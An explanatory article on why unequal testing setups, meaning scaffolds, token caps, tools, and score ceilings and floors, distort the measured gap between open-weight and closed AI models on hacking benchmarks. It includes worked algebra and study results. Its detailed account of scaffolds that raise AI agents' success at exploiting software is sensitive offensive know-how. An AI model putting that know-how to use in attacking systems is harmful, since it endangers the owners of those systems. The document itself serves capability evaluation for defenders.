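# How Unequal Testing Distorts the Gap Between Open-Weight and Closed AI Models at Hacking

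## How hacking agents are scored and how an unequal test distorts the gap

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters, the billions of numbers produced by training, are public. A closed model runs only on machines controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and everyone else uses it through an interface. As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and the strongest closed models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both kinds can find and exploit software weaknesses with little human help, and several institutes publish estimates of how far the open-weight models trail the closed ones.

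People care about the gap because open-weight models are harder to control after release. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Nobody can withdraw weights that others have already downloaded, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore describes the gap as the time defenders have to prepare, and in mid-2026 put it at 4 to 7 months.

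A hacking agent's test score depends on the model, but also on the software around it, the instructions, the time limits and the choice of tasks. If these suit one model better than the other, the measured gap between the two shifts even if neither model has changed.

### One agent, one challenge

A language model on its own only reads and writes text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold (often called a "harness"), which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps a record of the work so far. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

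The usual exercise for such agents is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a security puzzle with a secret string, the flag, hidden behind one or more deliberate weaknesses. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the target is a small website whose login requires several one-time passwords. The agent receives a short statement of the goal, the site's address and a copy of its source files. The copy contains a dummy flag, so the agent must get the real one from the live site, which runs in a separate container.

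The agent then works in rounds. In each round, the scaffold sends the model the original instructions and a record of the last three rounds. The model replies with a single command and some notes on what the last result meant, what the plan is and what to try next. The scaffold runs the command on a Linux machine and adds the output to the record. On this challenge, an agent would spend its early rounds reading the source files, where it has to notice two mistakes in the login code, and later exploit them on the live site. If that works, the site returns the flag, the agent submits it, and a program compares it with the answer key. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

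In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 40 hacking challenges. They limited each attempt to 15 rounds and capped the model's input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each model's main score was the share of challenges it solved.

A cyber range is a larger test, in which the agent must work through a simulated network in many steps, each depending on the one before. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Evaluators usually report the average number of steps the agent completed. The ranges are easier than real networks in some respects, because nobody defends them and the agent isn't penalised for noisy behaviour that would set off alarms.

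Five public test sets recur in the literature:

- **InterCode-CTF**, from *InterCode* (2023), has 100 tasks taken from picoCTF, a practice platform that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) rates at high-school level.
- **NYU CTF Bench** draws university-level tasks from CSAW, a competition that students at New York University organise.
- **Cybench** has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest.
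- **CyberGym** covers 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, and an agent succeeds mainly by producing an input that reproduces the crash.
- **ExploitBench**, by Lee and Brumley (2026), uses 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 separate marks per bug, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

### Three ways to state a gap

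The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its published results include all three usual measures.

**Percentage points** are the simplest way to state the gap. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard challenges that CAISI assembled, CAISI gives OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 a score of 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%, a measured gap of 39 points. (CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the tasks and estimated its results on the rest.) On CTF sets, the percentage is nearly always the share of tasks solved. For ExploitBench, CAISI reports the share of all available marks, so a model can score 20% or 30% without completing any exploit.

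**Scale points** try to get away from the particular test. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together from one big table of results. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

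p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), then equal e^(θ − δ). Put two models on the same task and the difficulty cancels, which leaves a ratio of odds that depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean tenfold odds, the same convention as the Elo ratings of chess players:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400).

A 200-point difference therefore multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to 3 in its DeepSeek report. If the weaker model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), the stronger model has odds of 3.2 to 1 and solves it 76% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that gives GPT-5.5 roughly 14 times the odds.

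This relies on the strong assumption that the ratio is the same on every task. The assumption does not hold for a model that is excellent at cryptography and poor at attacking websites, so that model's single score depends on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator included. The 460 points also combine five subjects, only one of which is hacking. For GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks alone.

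**Months behind** means the time between the release of a closed model and the later release of an open-weight model that matches it. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. Policymakers like this measure, but it depends on which closed models are counted. CAISI's DeepSeek chart includes only publicly released models. Including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Lee and Brumley tested under a special agreement while it was not public, would push the frontier forward.

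A single evaluation puts the gap at 39 percentage points on one cyber test, and at 460 scale points or 8 months across all its tests combined. No fixed rate converts one of these figures into another.

### The algebra of a shortfall

All three measures start from scores, and a score is what a model did in one particular setup. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of drawing out what a model can do, which includes choosing the scaffold, prompts and budget, and sometimes training the model further. The elicitation shortfall is the best score the model could reach within stated limits, minus the score it got in the test. The limits are needed because a model with unlimited attempts and money has no obvious best score.

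From that definition, each measured score equals the best reachable score minus the shortfall. Subtract the open-weight model's score from the closed model's and the terms rearrange to

measured gap = true gap + open model's shortfall − closed model's shortfall,

where the true gap is the difference between the two best reachable scores. Suppose the closed model could reach 60 and the open-weight model 50, so that the true gap is 10. These numbers, like all those in the table, are invented for illustration.

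| Illustration | Closed model's score | Open-weight model's score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup suits the closed model | 60 − 5 = 55 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 20 |
| Setup suits both equally | 60 − 10 = 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 |
| Setup suits the open-weight model | 60 − 15 = 45 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 0 |

The shortfalls add up to 20 in every row, but the gap ranges from double its true size to zero because it is distorted by the difference between the two shortfalls. A mediocre scaffold that lowers each model's score by 10 points gives the same correct gap as an excellent one that lowers neither, although the mediocre one would badly understate how dangerous each model is. Similarly, a new tool that raises both scores by 8 points leaves the gap unchanged, but if it raises one by 8 and the other by 2, the gap changes by 6, in a direction that depends on which model gained more.

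Changing the scaffold can help one model and hurt another. Zhang and colleagues tested two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on Cybench with several scaffolds, keeping the best of three attempts at each task. Both models solved 17.5% of the tasks with the standard scaffold. With one that gave the agent a fuller terminal, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%, turning a tie into a 10-point gap. On 40 tasks, that is one more success for Claude and three fewer for GPT-4o, so some of it may be luck. Still, a gap measured with a single scaffold may partly reflect the choice of scaffold.

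Even with identical settings, one model's score can fall further short of its ability than another's. The standard Cybench setup capped each reply at 2,000 tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview often returned an empty reply under that cap, so Zhang and colleagues raised its limit to 32,768. If they had kept the 2,000-token cap for every model, o1-preview would have lost points for a reason that had little to do with hacking.

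The natural remedy is to look for the best setup for each model separately. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) recommends this because elicitation techniques do not reliably transfer from one model to another. Its experiments covered 14 models in 80 configurations, with at least ten runs per prompt variation on each challenge, and counted only the best configuration for each model and challenge. The resulting score shows that a model can do at least that well, but a better setup may still exist. The best of several noisy results is also partly luck, so trying more configurations tends to inflate a model's score by chance as well as find real improvements. The search therefore has to be about equally thorough for both models before the difference between their scores is a fair measure of the gap.

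The closed model can have the larger shortfall, because closed models come with safety filters and a refusal counts as a failure whatever the model could have done. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly on 3CB for this reason. CAISI avoided much of the problem in its GLM-5.2 evaluation by testing Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their system-level safeguards switched off. AISI acknowledges that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to optimise for them. But the gap AISI measured is too wide only if the same setup underestimates closed models by less.

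A second kind of error pushes scores up. Many CTF challenges have published write-ups, explanations of how someone solved them, often with the flag included. A model that met the write-up in training, or finds it on the web during the test, can submit the right string without doing the work. The scoring program can't tell the difference. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) makes a related complaint about agents that learn from their own successful runs: the flag verifies the run, and the path to it goes unexamined. Call the points a model gains this way its inflation, and define the best reachable score as what it could do without them. Each measured score is then the best reachable score, minus the shortfall, plus the inflation, and

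measured gap = true gap + (open model's shortfall − closed model's shortfall) + (closed model's inflation − open model's inflation).

The signs in the last bracket are reversed because inflation of the open-weight model's score narrows the gap, while a shortfall widens it. The two errors can cancel. For the first row of the table, suppose, again purely as an illustration, that known solutions add 10 points to the open-weight model's score and none to the closed model's. The scores become 55 and 45, and the measured gap is 10 points, which is correct. An evaluator who fixed only one of the two 10-point errors would make the measured gap less accurate.

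Some evidence suggests that the inflation term matters in practice, although it comes from tests of general ability, not hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private data and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Public answers may have helped open-weight models more than closed ones, or the private tests may have covered skills at which open-weight models are weaker. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

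### Tests that are too hard or too easy

The algebra works for any pair of scores, but scores can only range from 0% to 100%, and differences in ability barely show up near either end. The table shows the size of this effect on CAISI's scale by applying a constant 200-point advantage to tasks of different difficulty. The success rates are illustrations calculated from the formula above, not test results.

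| Weaker model solves | Stronger model, 200 points ahead, solves | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 26% | 16 |
| 50% | 76% | 26 |
| 90% | 96.6% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. Someone could make open-weight models appear to have caught up, without misreporting any scores, by choosing a test from the top or bottom of the table.

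The clearest real example comes from mathematics. On a set of 30 competition problems in the style of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 97%. On the CTF challenges, the same two models were 39 points apart. They may well be closer in mathematics than in hacking, but this test can't establish that because GPT-5.5 already has the maximum score. Hacking tests can also become too easy to separate the best models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten the most difficult cyber range that AISI had built. Completing that range no longer distinguishes the two, and it would not reveal whether a third model was well ahead of both. The highest possible score can also be below 100% when some tasks are broken. *Hacking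 CTFs with Plain Agents* dropped several unsolvable challenges from InterCode-CTF before scoring anything.

The opposite problem, a floor, is more common for open-weight models on hard tasks. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to address it. None of the eight publicly deployed models that took the main version of the test achieved arbitrary code execution, the top mark, on any of the 41 bugs. (GPT-5.5 did so once, in a separate trial with OpenAI's own command-line software.) Mythos Preview achieved it on 18. If the test had scored only the top mark, all eight public models would have tied at zero. Its 16 steps distinguish the model that took control of the program's execution on one bug from those that could do little more than crash the browser engine.

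UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows the same thing with open-weight models. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, reached the top mark on 0 of 41 bugs, against an average of 20 for the most cyber-capable models. Counting all the marks, though, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. There was real progress from one open-weight model to the next, and Kimi K3's zero conceals it. (CAISI's earlier report had GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, so a couple of points either way deserve no great weight.)

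A score of zero is also weaker evidence of inability than it looks. A model with a 7% chance of solving each of 41 independent tasks would fail all of them about one time in twenty. One attempt at each of 41 tasks therefore can't reliably distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in fourteen tries, a difference that matters greatly to a defender.

Floor scores hide how much a weak scaffold holds a model back, as well as gaps between models. Suppose an open-weight model scores zero on a test, and still scores zero when an evaluator tries a better scaffold. The better scaffold may still have helped. It could have taken the model from a fifth to four fifths of the way through every task, and a pass/fail score would record none of that progress.

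### From points to months

Suppose the closed frontier, meaning the best closed score at each date, gains a steady 3 percentage points a month. (This is another illustration with invented numbers.) The best closed model scores 60 today, the best of four months ago scored 48, and the best of six months ago scored 42. An open-weight model that could reach 48 is four months behind. If the test has a 6-point shortfall for that model and none for the closed ones, it scores 42, and the evaluator reports six months. The general rule is

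extra months = extra points of shortfall / points the frontier gains per month,

which here is 6/3 = 2. The slower the frontier moves, the more a given testing error costs. At 1 point a month the same 6-point shortfall would add half a year.

In practice, the rate varies. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the leading open-weight models had trailed in general ability by an average of 8 index points and four months since January 2026, or about 2 points a month. An earlier version of the comparison gave 7 points and three months, or about 2.3 points a month. The points in the two versions are also not quite equivalent. Epoch AI likened the earlier 7-point gap to the distance between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, but those models are less than 3 points apart in the later data, presumably because the index shifted as Epoch AI added new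 results.

For hacking alone, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, an index score of 160 in October 2026, against 171 for the closed leaders, and put it 6 to 7 months behind. The closed models improved unevenly over those months, although the gap implies an average gain of just under 2 points a month. Their top score rose 8 points in about a month, from 157 for GPT-5.4 in March to 165 for Mythos Preview in April, then took until the autumn to reach 171. A testing error of 6 points could therefore change the estimated gap by about a month when scores were rising quickly, and by as much as half a year when they were rising slowly. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores come from only a few tests, so errors of a few points are plausible.

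A gap in points compares the open-weight model with today's best closed model, but a lag in months compares it with an older one, so any points the older model lost to a weak setup distort the lag. Suppose, in the earlier example where the frontier gains 3 points a month, that the open-weight model now gets an excellent setup and scores its full 48. The evaluator takes the closed models' scores from past reports, which used a cruder scaffold that lowered each model's score by 6 points. The closed model from two months ago could have reached 54 but was recorded at 48, so the open-weight model appears to be two months behind when it is actually four months behind.

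## Agent scaffolds and tools

The choice of scaffold can double a model's score. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on the same 33 Cybench challenges, with the same time limits. The model solved 15 challenges each in Claude Code and Codex, the command-line coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It solved 10 each in Mistral AI's Vibe and a small scaffold written by a language model, and 7 in CAI, an open-source framework built for security work. Most of the authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes both CAI and the model, so they had no commercial reason to want CAI to score lowest.

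The scaffolds differ in many ways, so it is hard to say what caused the spread in scores. CAI stops after 100 turns and offers only a small set of tools. Over the whole test, the model ran 386 commands in CAI and 8,370 in Claude Code, and the Claude Code runs cost seven times as much. But spending can't fully explain the spread, because Codex matched Claude Code's score for a third of the price.

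### What each part is for

The work loop, the repeated exchange of commands and results, lets an agent act alone. Early systems such as PentestGPT, from 2023, lacked one, so a person had to run each command and pass the output back, as He, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*. The loop also sets the rules for stopping. In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) allowed $3 for each challenge from NYU CTF Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often worked until the money ran out, whereas GPT-4o most often gave up before then. A loop that made the model keep trying might have helped GPT-4o more than Claude.

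Tools let the model operate programs designed for people. Ghidra, which turns a compiled program back into something like source code, has no direct command line, so D-CIPHER supplies two simple commands that run it and return the result. EnIGMA, an earlier CTF agent, also had interactive tools, which the model can keep using over several exchanges, but D-CIPHER left those out. When Gemini 1.5 Flash opened an interactive reverse-engineering program anyway, it couldn't use the program properly. However, a long list of tools with wordy instructions can distract a model from the few it needs.

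A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. The original NYU CTF agent kept a full record of its work, and long command outputs eventually filled the context. Later scaffolds shorten the record. EnIGMA has a model summarise command outputs for the main agent. D-CIPHER cuts each output at 25,000 characters, and for long tasks it keeps only the last five commands and results, along with the model's notes on its reasoning. Either method can discard a detail that matters later, and a model that takes poor notes presumably loses more this way.

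D-CIPHER also divides the work among agents. An auto-prompter first explores the challenge for up to five rounds and writes the planner's instructions. The planner then examines the challenge, makes a plan and assigns one task at a time, each to a new executor. The executor starts with an empty record, works for up to 100 rounds and returns a short summary. The planner receives only these summaries, so failed attempts don't clutter its context and it can keep track of the overall goal.

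Validation matters most outside CTFs. A CTF has an answer key to check flags against, but real software has no equivalent for checking bug reports, and models report many bugs that don't exist. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, therefore has some agents look for bugs and others try to disprove the findings. A fresh agent then checks the surviving reports against the source code. On a test that penalises false alarms, a scaffold like this would mostly help the model that raises more of them.

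### Why the gains are unequal

A scaffold part that repairs one kind of failure adds roughly

gain = share of runs lost to that failure × chance of success once it is repaired.

Suppose an open-weight model loses 40% of its runs to badly formatted commands, and would solve 30% of those runs if the scaffold fixed the formatting. It gains 12 points. A closed model that loses 5% of its runs this way, and would solve 80% of them, gains 4. The gap narrows by 8 points. On much harder challenges, the open-weight model might solve only 5% of the rescued runs, for a gain of 2 points, while the closed model solves 60% and gains 3. Now the same repair widens the gap slightly. (These numbers are invented, but they show why "weaker models gain more from scaffolds" can't be a general rule.)

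TrustedSec's *Benchmarking self hosted LLMs for offensive security* applies the first half of this reasoning to its own results. The company deliberately gave its models plain tool descriptions, and it expects better ones to particularly help models that get the format of a command wrong, rather than models that don't know which attack to use.

Udeshi and colleagues' results show the opposite pattern. They ran the older NYU agent and D-CIPHER with the same two closed models on three sets of challenges. The figures are percentages of challenges solved, and the difference between the models is in percentage points.

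| Test set | Older agent: Claude 3.5 Sonnet / GPT-4o | Gap | D-CIPHER: Claude 3.5 Sonnet / GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench (200 tasks) | 13.0 / 6.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 / 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 15.0 / 12.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 / 12.5 | 10.0 |
| HackTheBox (50 tasks) | 38.0 / 16.0 | 22.0 | 44.0 / 16.0 | 28.0 |

The stronger model gained on all three sets and the weaker one on only the first. Claude's gain on the two smaller sets was only three challenges, so the exact sizes of the gains mean little. EnIGMA's 13.5% with Claude on NYU CTF Bench doesn't belong in the table, because Udeshi and colleagues copied it from EnIGMA's own publication. They found that newer model versions raised even the older agent's scores close to EnIGMA's, so part of D-CIPHER's apparent 5.5-point advantage over EnIGMA may come from model updates.

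Removing parts of D-CIPHER also affected the models unequally. Without the planner, Claude lost 5 points on NYU CTF Bench and GPT-4o lost 1.5. Without the auto-prompter, Claude rose from 19% to 22% and GPT-4o fell from 10.5% to 9.5%, so an evaluator who left it out would have reported a gap of 12.5 points instead of 8.5.

The open-weight model in these experiments, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 3%. With the smaller Llama 3.3 70B as executor, it solved nothing. The Llama models often wrote commands in the wrong syntax, so the scaffold treated them as text and never ran them. Udeshi and colleagues concluded that the 405B model couldn't work as an agent, but they also suggested that D-CIPHER might need a simpler way for models to issue commands. If a more tolerant scaffold would have run those commands, some of Llama's failures, and so some of the gap, reflect an elicitation shortfall rather than weaker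 hacking ability.

### Ten models and a better toolbox

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026) extended D-CIPHER and tested ten newer models from seven providers on all 200 NYU CTF Bench challenges. Claude 4.5 Opus came first with 59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 52%. The best score in the original D-CIPHER experiments was 22%.

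For the new version, Merves and colleagues also replaced the original Ubuntu environment, a general-purpose version of Linux, with one built on Kali, a version for security testers. The new environment had more than 100 hacking tools installed, and they added agents that find out which tools are available. The switch from Ubuntu to Kali raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 of the 200 challenges, which is more than the 7-point gap between the two best models. Comparing one model's Kali score with another's Ubuntu score could easily put them in the wrong order.

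It is less clear how better tools change the gap when both models get them. They may help the weaker model more, because a strong model can often install or write whatever a bare machine lacks. But a hundred programs are useful only to a model that knows which one to pick, which may favor the stronger model. The single figure of 9.5 points doesn't show which models gained most.

The extra agents and instructions did worse than the tools. Auto-prompting and tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores in the well-equipped environment. Pairing a stronger planner with a weaker executor brought no meaningful benefit, and using one model for both roles consistently worked better. In the earlier experiments, replacing D-CIPHER's Claude 3.5 Sonnet executor with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku also cut the score from 19% to 13%. These results suggest that a better planner may not make up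 for a weak open-weight executor. Merves and colleagues also caution that their scores partly reflect how well each model works with the tools and interfaces, so hacking skill does not explain all of the difference between models.

### IronCurtain and the single-bug experiment

The boldest claims for scaffolds come from people who look for bugs in real software. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos (2026) argues that discovering new vulnerabilities depends on organising the work and is not limited to restricted models such as Mythos Preview. The evidence comes from IronCurtain, an open-source scaffold Provos designed.

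In its bug-finding workflow, an orchestrator decides which specialist agent should work next without ever reading the target's source code. It relies on a journal that agents can add to but not delete from. Each specialist starts with an empty context and reads what it needs from the journal and other files. For validation, agents may guess by reading code but must confirm their guesses by running it.

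Provos first tried this on a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a leading discovery by Mythos. Provos had introduced the flaw in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified it but produced no working demonstration, because the agent's environment couldn't start a copy of OpenBSD. Provos completed the work with Opus 4.6 and some manual steering, then changed the workflow so that agents could test a single function before attempting a whole system. After that, the workflow ran without manual steering, although Provos still helped confirm some results.

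Provos then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.1 without changing the rest of the scaffold. GLM-5.1 found a memory-handling flaw that had been in a widely used library for eighteen years. It used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, against about 10 million for the closed models Opus and Sonnet. A smaller model, distilled from Qwen 3.5, couldn't run the workflow at all, so "any model" in the title is an exaggeration. A few discoveries also aren't enough to estimate how often each model would succeed, which is necessary for measuring the gap.

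Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (2026) reports a more systematic comparison. Five open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for one known bug in four versions. Two versions were compiled, so the models had to work from machine code without the readable source. Each model tried the task in plain Claude Code and in two successive versions of IronCurtain. The IronCurtain tests included ten runs for each combination of model and bug version. The open-weight models trailed on the harder, compiled versions, with the following results.

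| Scaffold | Open-weight combinations that passed | Opus combinations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 2 of 10 | 2 of 2 |
| IronCurtain, first version | 4 of 10 | 2 of 2 |
| IronCurtain, improved version | 9 of 10 | 2 of 2 |

Expressed as pass rates, the gap shrinks from 80 points to 60 and then to 10. Iozzo concludes that a good scaffold closes most of it. One of the open-weight models, GLM-5.1, hardly needed the help, since Iozzo found that it matched Opus across the board. If that includes the plain Claude Code runs, both of the early passes were GLM-5.1's, and the other four models rose from 0 of 8 to 2 and then to 7. (GLM-5, which has the same base model, did worse, so the difference between those two comes from later training.)

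The open-weight models improved a lot, but the conclusion about the gap is weaker than it looks. Opus scored at the ceiling from the start, so the test couldn't show any benefit it got from IronCurtain. A harder set of bugs might have shown both kinds of model improving by the same amount.

The test also used only one bug. The ten combinations were five models facing two forms of it, and a hint that helps with one form will probably help with the other. The guidance in the improved IronCurtain came closer to describing that bug, so some of the jump from 4 to 9 may come from telling the models where to look, much as the security company AISLE did openly when it tested small models on narrowed tasks. Running the improved scaffold on several unrelated bugs would separate the effect of the guidance from that of the rest of the scaffold. So would adding the same guidance to plain Claude Code and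 seeing how much of the jump remained.

Udeshi and colleagues took a precaution worth copying. They developed D-CIPHER on 55 challenges separate from the ones they later reported results on, so they didn't tune its design to those. The small generated scaffold in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' comparison was less protected from such tuning, because an automated process had kept or rejected changes to it based on how they affected Cybench scores.

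Repeated runs can also account for part of an improvement. If one success is enough to pass, a model with a 10% chance of success per run passes 65% of the time when it gets ten runs. A difference in the number of runs or the rule for passing could produce an increase as small as the one from 2 passes to 4.

The baseline wasn't neutral either, because Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models, and companies often train a model in the scaffold they sell with it. In Sukhareva (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.0% in Terminus 2, an independent scaffold, a difference of 5.1 points. Opus 4.7 scored 68.9% in Claude Code and 66.1% in Terminus 2, a difference of 2.8 points. GPT-5.5's lead therefore ranges from 9.1 to 17.0 points, depending on which scores one compares. If Opus got a similar boost in Iozzo's baseline, part of the 80-point gap came from testing it in Anthropic's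 own scaffold.

But the maker's scaffold is not always the best one, so an evaluator can't choose a scaffold based only on which company made the model. *Agent Harness Engineering* notes that Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in a custom scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The model that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used did better in Claude Code than in CAI, the framework from the model's own maker.

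Other security firms have reported near-parity, with similar limits. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* found that a Qwen model running on a laptop could almost match leading cloud models at security reviews, "but only with the right scaffolding". On two applications, the Qwen model's lists of findings were about as long as the cloud models' lists, but length doesn't measure accuracy. Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* tested eight models in the same scaffold on a codebase with 15 known issues. DeepSeek V4 found 8, GLM-5.2 found 7 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 6. Hacktron wasn't sure why Opus did so badly, but suspected safety guardrails or excessive second-guessing. If guardrails were responsible, the result is weak evidence that the open-weight models are better at finding bugs.

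### Scaffolds that change the ranking

Controlled experiments outside hacking can help show whether changing the scaffold only shifts every model's score or also changes which model scores highest. The most careful, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), tested five closed models on 139 questions from GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, files and code. Each model had three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds. The baseline was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second scaffold divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

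On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault at the provider. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, because most of the failures occurred with the more elaborate scaffolds.

A scaffold can lower a model's score. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, got only 22.6% of the easier questions right when it had to write its plan first, about 23 points below its best result. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in the same scaffold. Comparing the two models in that scaffold gives a gap of 62 points, but the gap is only about 40 points when each model uses its best scaffold.

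Changing the scaffold can also change which model ranks higher. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 86.0% to 82.2% when both models planned first. With the planner, actor and rater scaffold, Gemini fell to 75.2%, while Starace's figures imply about 78% for GPT-5.5. The two scaffolds had the same tools. The leads are small enough to be due to chance, but Gemini's 11-point drop is harder to explain that way.

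Evidence from larger studies is mixed. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the order of frontier models reversed from one scaffold to another. Starace cites another study, covering 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which scores shifted but the order stayed stable. These findings are compatible if scaffolds change the order of models with similar ability but not of models that are far apart. Even then, scaffolds would make estimates of the gap in months less reliable, because those estimates depend on deciding which of several similar closed models an open-weight model has matched.

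*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem, in which the scaffold does the work that the test is meant to measure. The paper's benchmark asks an agent to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit a clean list. In the normal setup, the scaffold did nearly all of this. It retried failed requests, paged through the results, cleaned the data and submitted the answer. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

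The scoring was also faulty because it checked a submission's format but not whether the records were correct. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then made the models do the whole job and scored the records against the true list. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1, and the two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored zero. To check which change mattered, they ran seven of the models with every combination of old or new scaffold and old or new scoring. With only the scoring changed, all seven still tied because the old scaffold had submitted the same file for each.

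The gap between the best closed model and the open-weight ones was either zero or close to the maximum, depending on how much of the mechanical work the scaffold did. Neither result is a good measure of reasoning. In an intermediate setup, where the scaffold handled the mechanical steps, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records, but in the full test it submitted an empty list. A hacking scaffold that chooses the targets, runs the scanners and checks the results could hide differences between models in the same way. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of the model's own capability should let the model make the decisions, while a test of what an attacker could do with it should include any scaffold that an attacker could realistically build.

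The same team also tested three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Switching the scaffold changed one model's score by as much as 27 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But each model ran 15 tasks in each scaffold, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and none of the differences were statistically significant.

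### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

Many practitioners now think elaborate scaffolds compensated for weak models. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for penetration testing, describes how researchers in that field adopted simpler designs as models became more capable. The same happened in software engineering, where mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, gets competitive results with a frontier model. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), its score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. Merves and colleagues' finding that prompts and tips often hurt performance also fits this view.

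The choice of scaffold still matters, even though simple scaffolds can succeed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* also reports scores for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless, a narrower design that gives the model less freedom. Complexity was a poor guide to performance, and the survey puts more weight on how well the scaffold presents commands and results to the model. The switch to Kali showed that tools can matter a great deal even when extra agents don't.

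Starace tested the claim directly, after predicting that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. With faulty runs excluded, the prediction held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. This is plausibly because Opus could solve most of the easy questions with any scaffold but still had room to improve on the hard ones.

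There are two reasons to be cautious about the 28 points. The simple baseline had different tools from the other scaffolds, and Opus did about equally well in both of the elaborate ones, so the tools may have mattered as much as the planning. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning for every run. With it on, Opus might have done more of the planning unaided and gained less from a scaffold that forced it to plan. The experiment shows that models can remain sensitive to scaffolding as they improve, but not that the strongest models always gain most.

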